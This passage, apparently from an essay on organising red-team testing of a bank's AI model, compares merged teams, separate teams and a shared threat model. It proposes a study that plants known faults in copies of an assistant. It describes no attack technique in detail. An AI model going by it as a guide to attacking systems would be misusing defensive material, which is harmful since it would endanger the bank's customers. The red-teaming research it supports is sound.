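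LevelBlue sells both services, so it has a reason to recommend buying both. The order still makes sense, because a realistic attack on an unfinished system may reveal only an exposed password. But both tests concern attackers, so the bank would have to add a test with ordinary customers, and its threat model should include those customers from the start.

Sharing a threat model can fail if the teams only exchange finished reports. The conversation team may describe an attack in words that mean little to the people who manage permissions, or each team may assume that another is testing the connection between them. The bank should make one person responsible for every chain on the list, with authority to call the specialists together.

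There is very little evidence on which approach would find the most serious faults for the same money: this arrangement, a merged team or entirely separate tests. Majumdar and colleagues offer a framework and Sinha and colleagues offer a position paper, but neither includes a trial. Bullwinkel and colleagues report extensive experience but don't compare their results with what separate teams would have found on the same products.

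Researchers could run such a comparison by building several copies of an assistant and planting known faults in each. Some faults would lie in a single component, some would cause harm only in combination, and some would affect ordinary users without an attack. Merged teams, separate teams, and separate teams with a shared threat model would then test the copies with the same total hours and access. If the merged teams found more of the combined faults but fewer of the difficult faults within a single component, companies could see what they would gain and lose by merging their teams.
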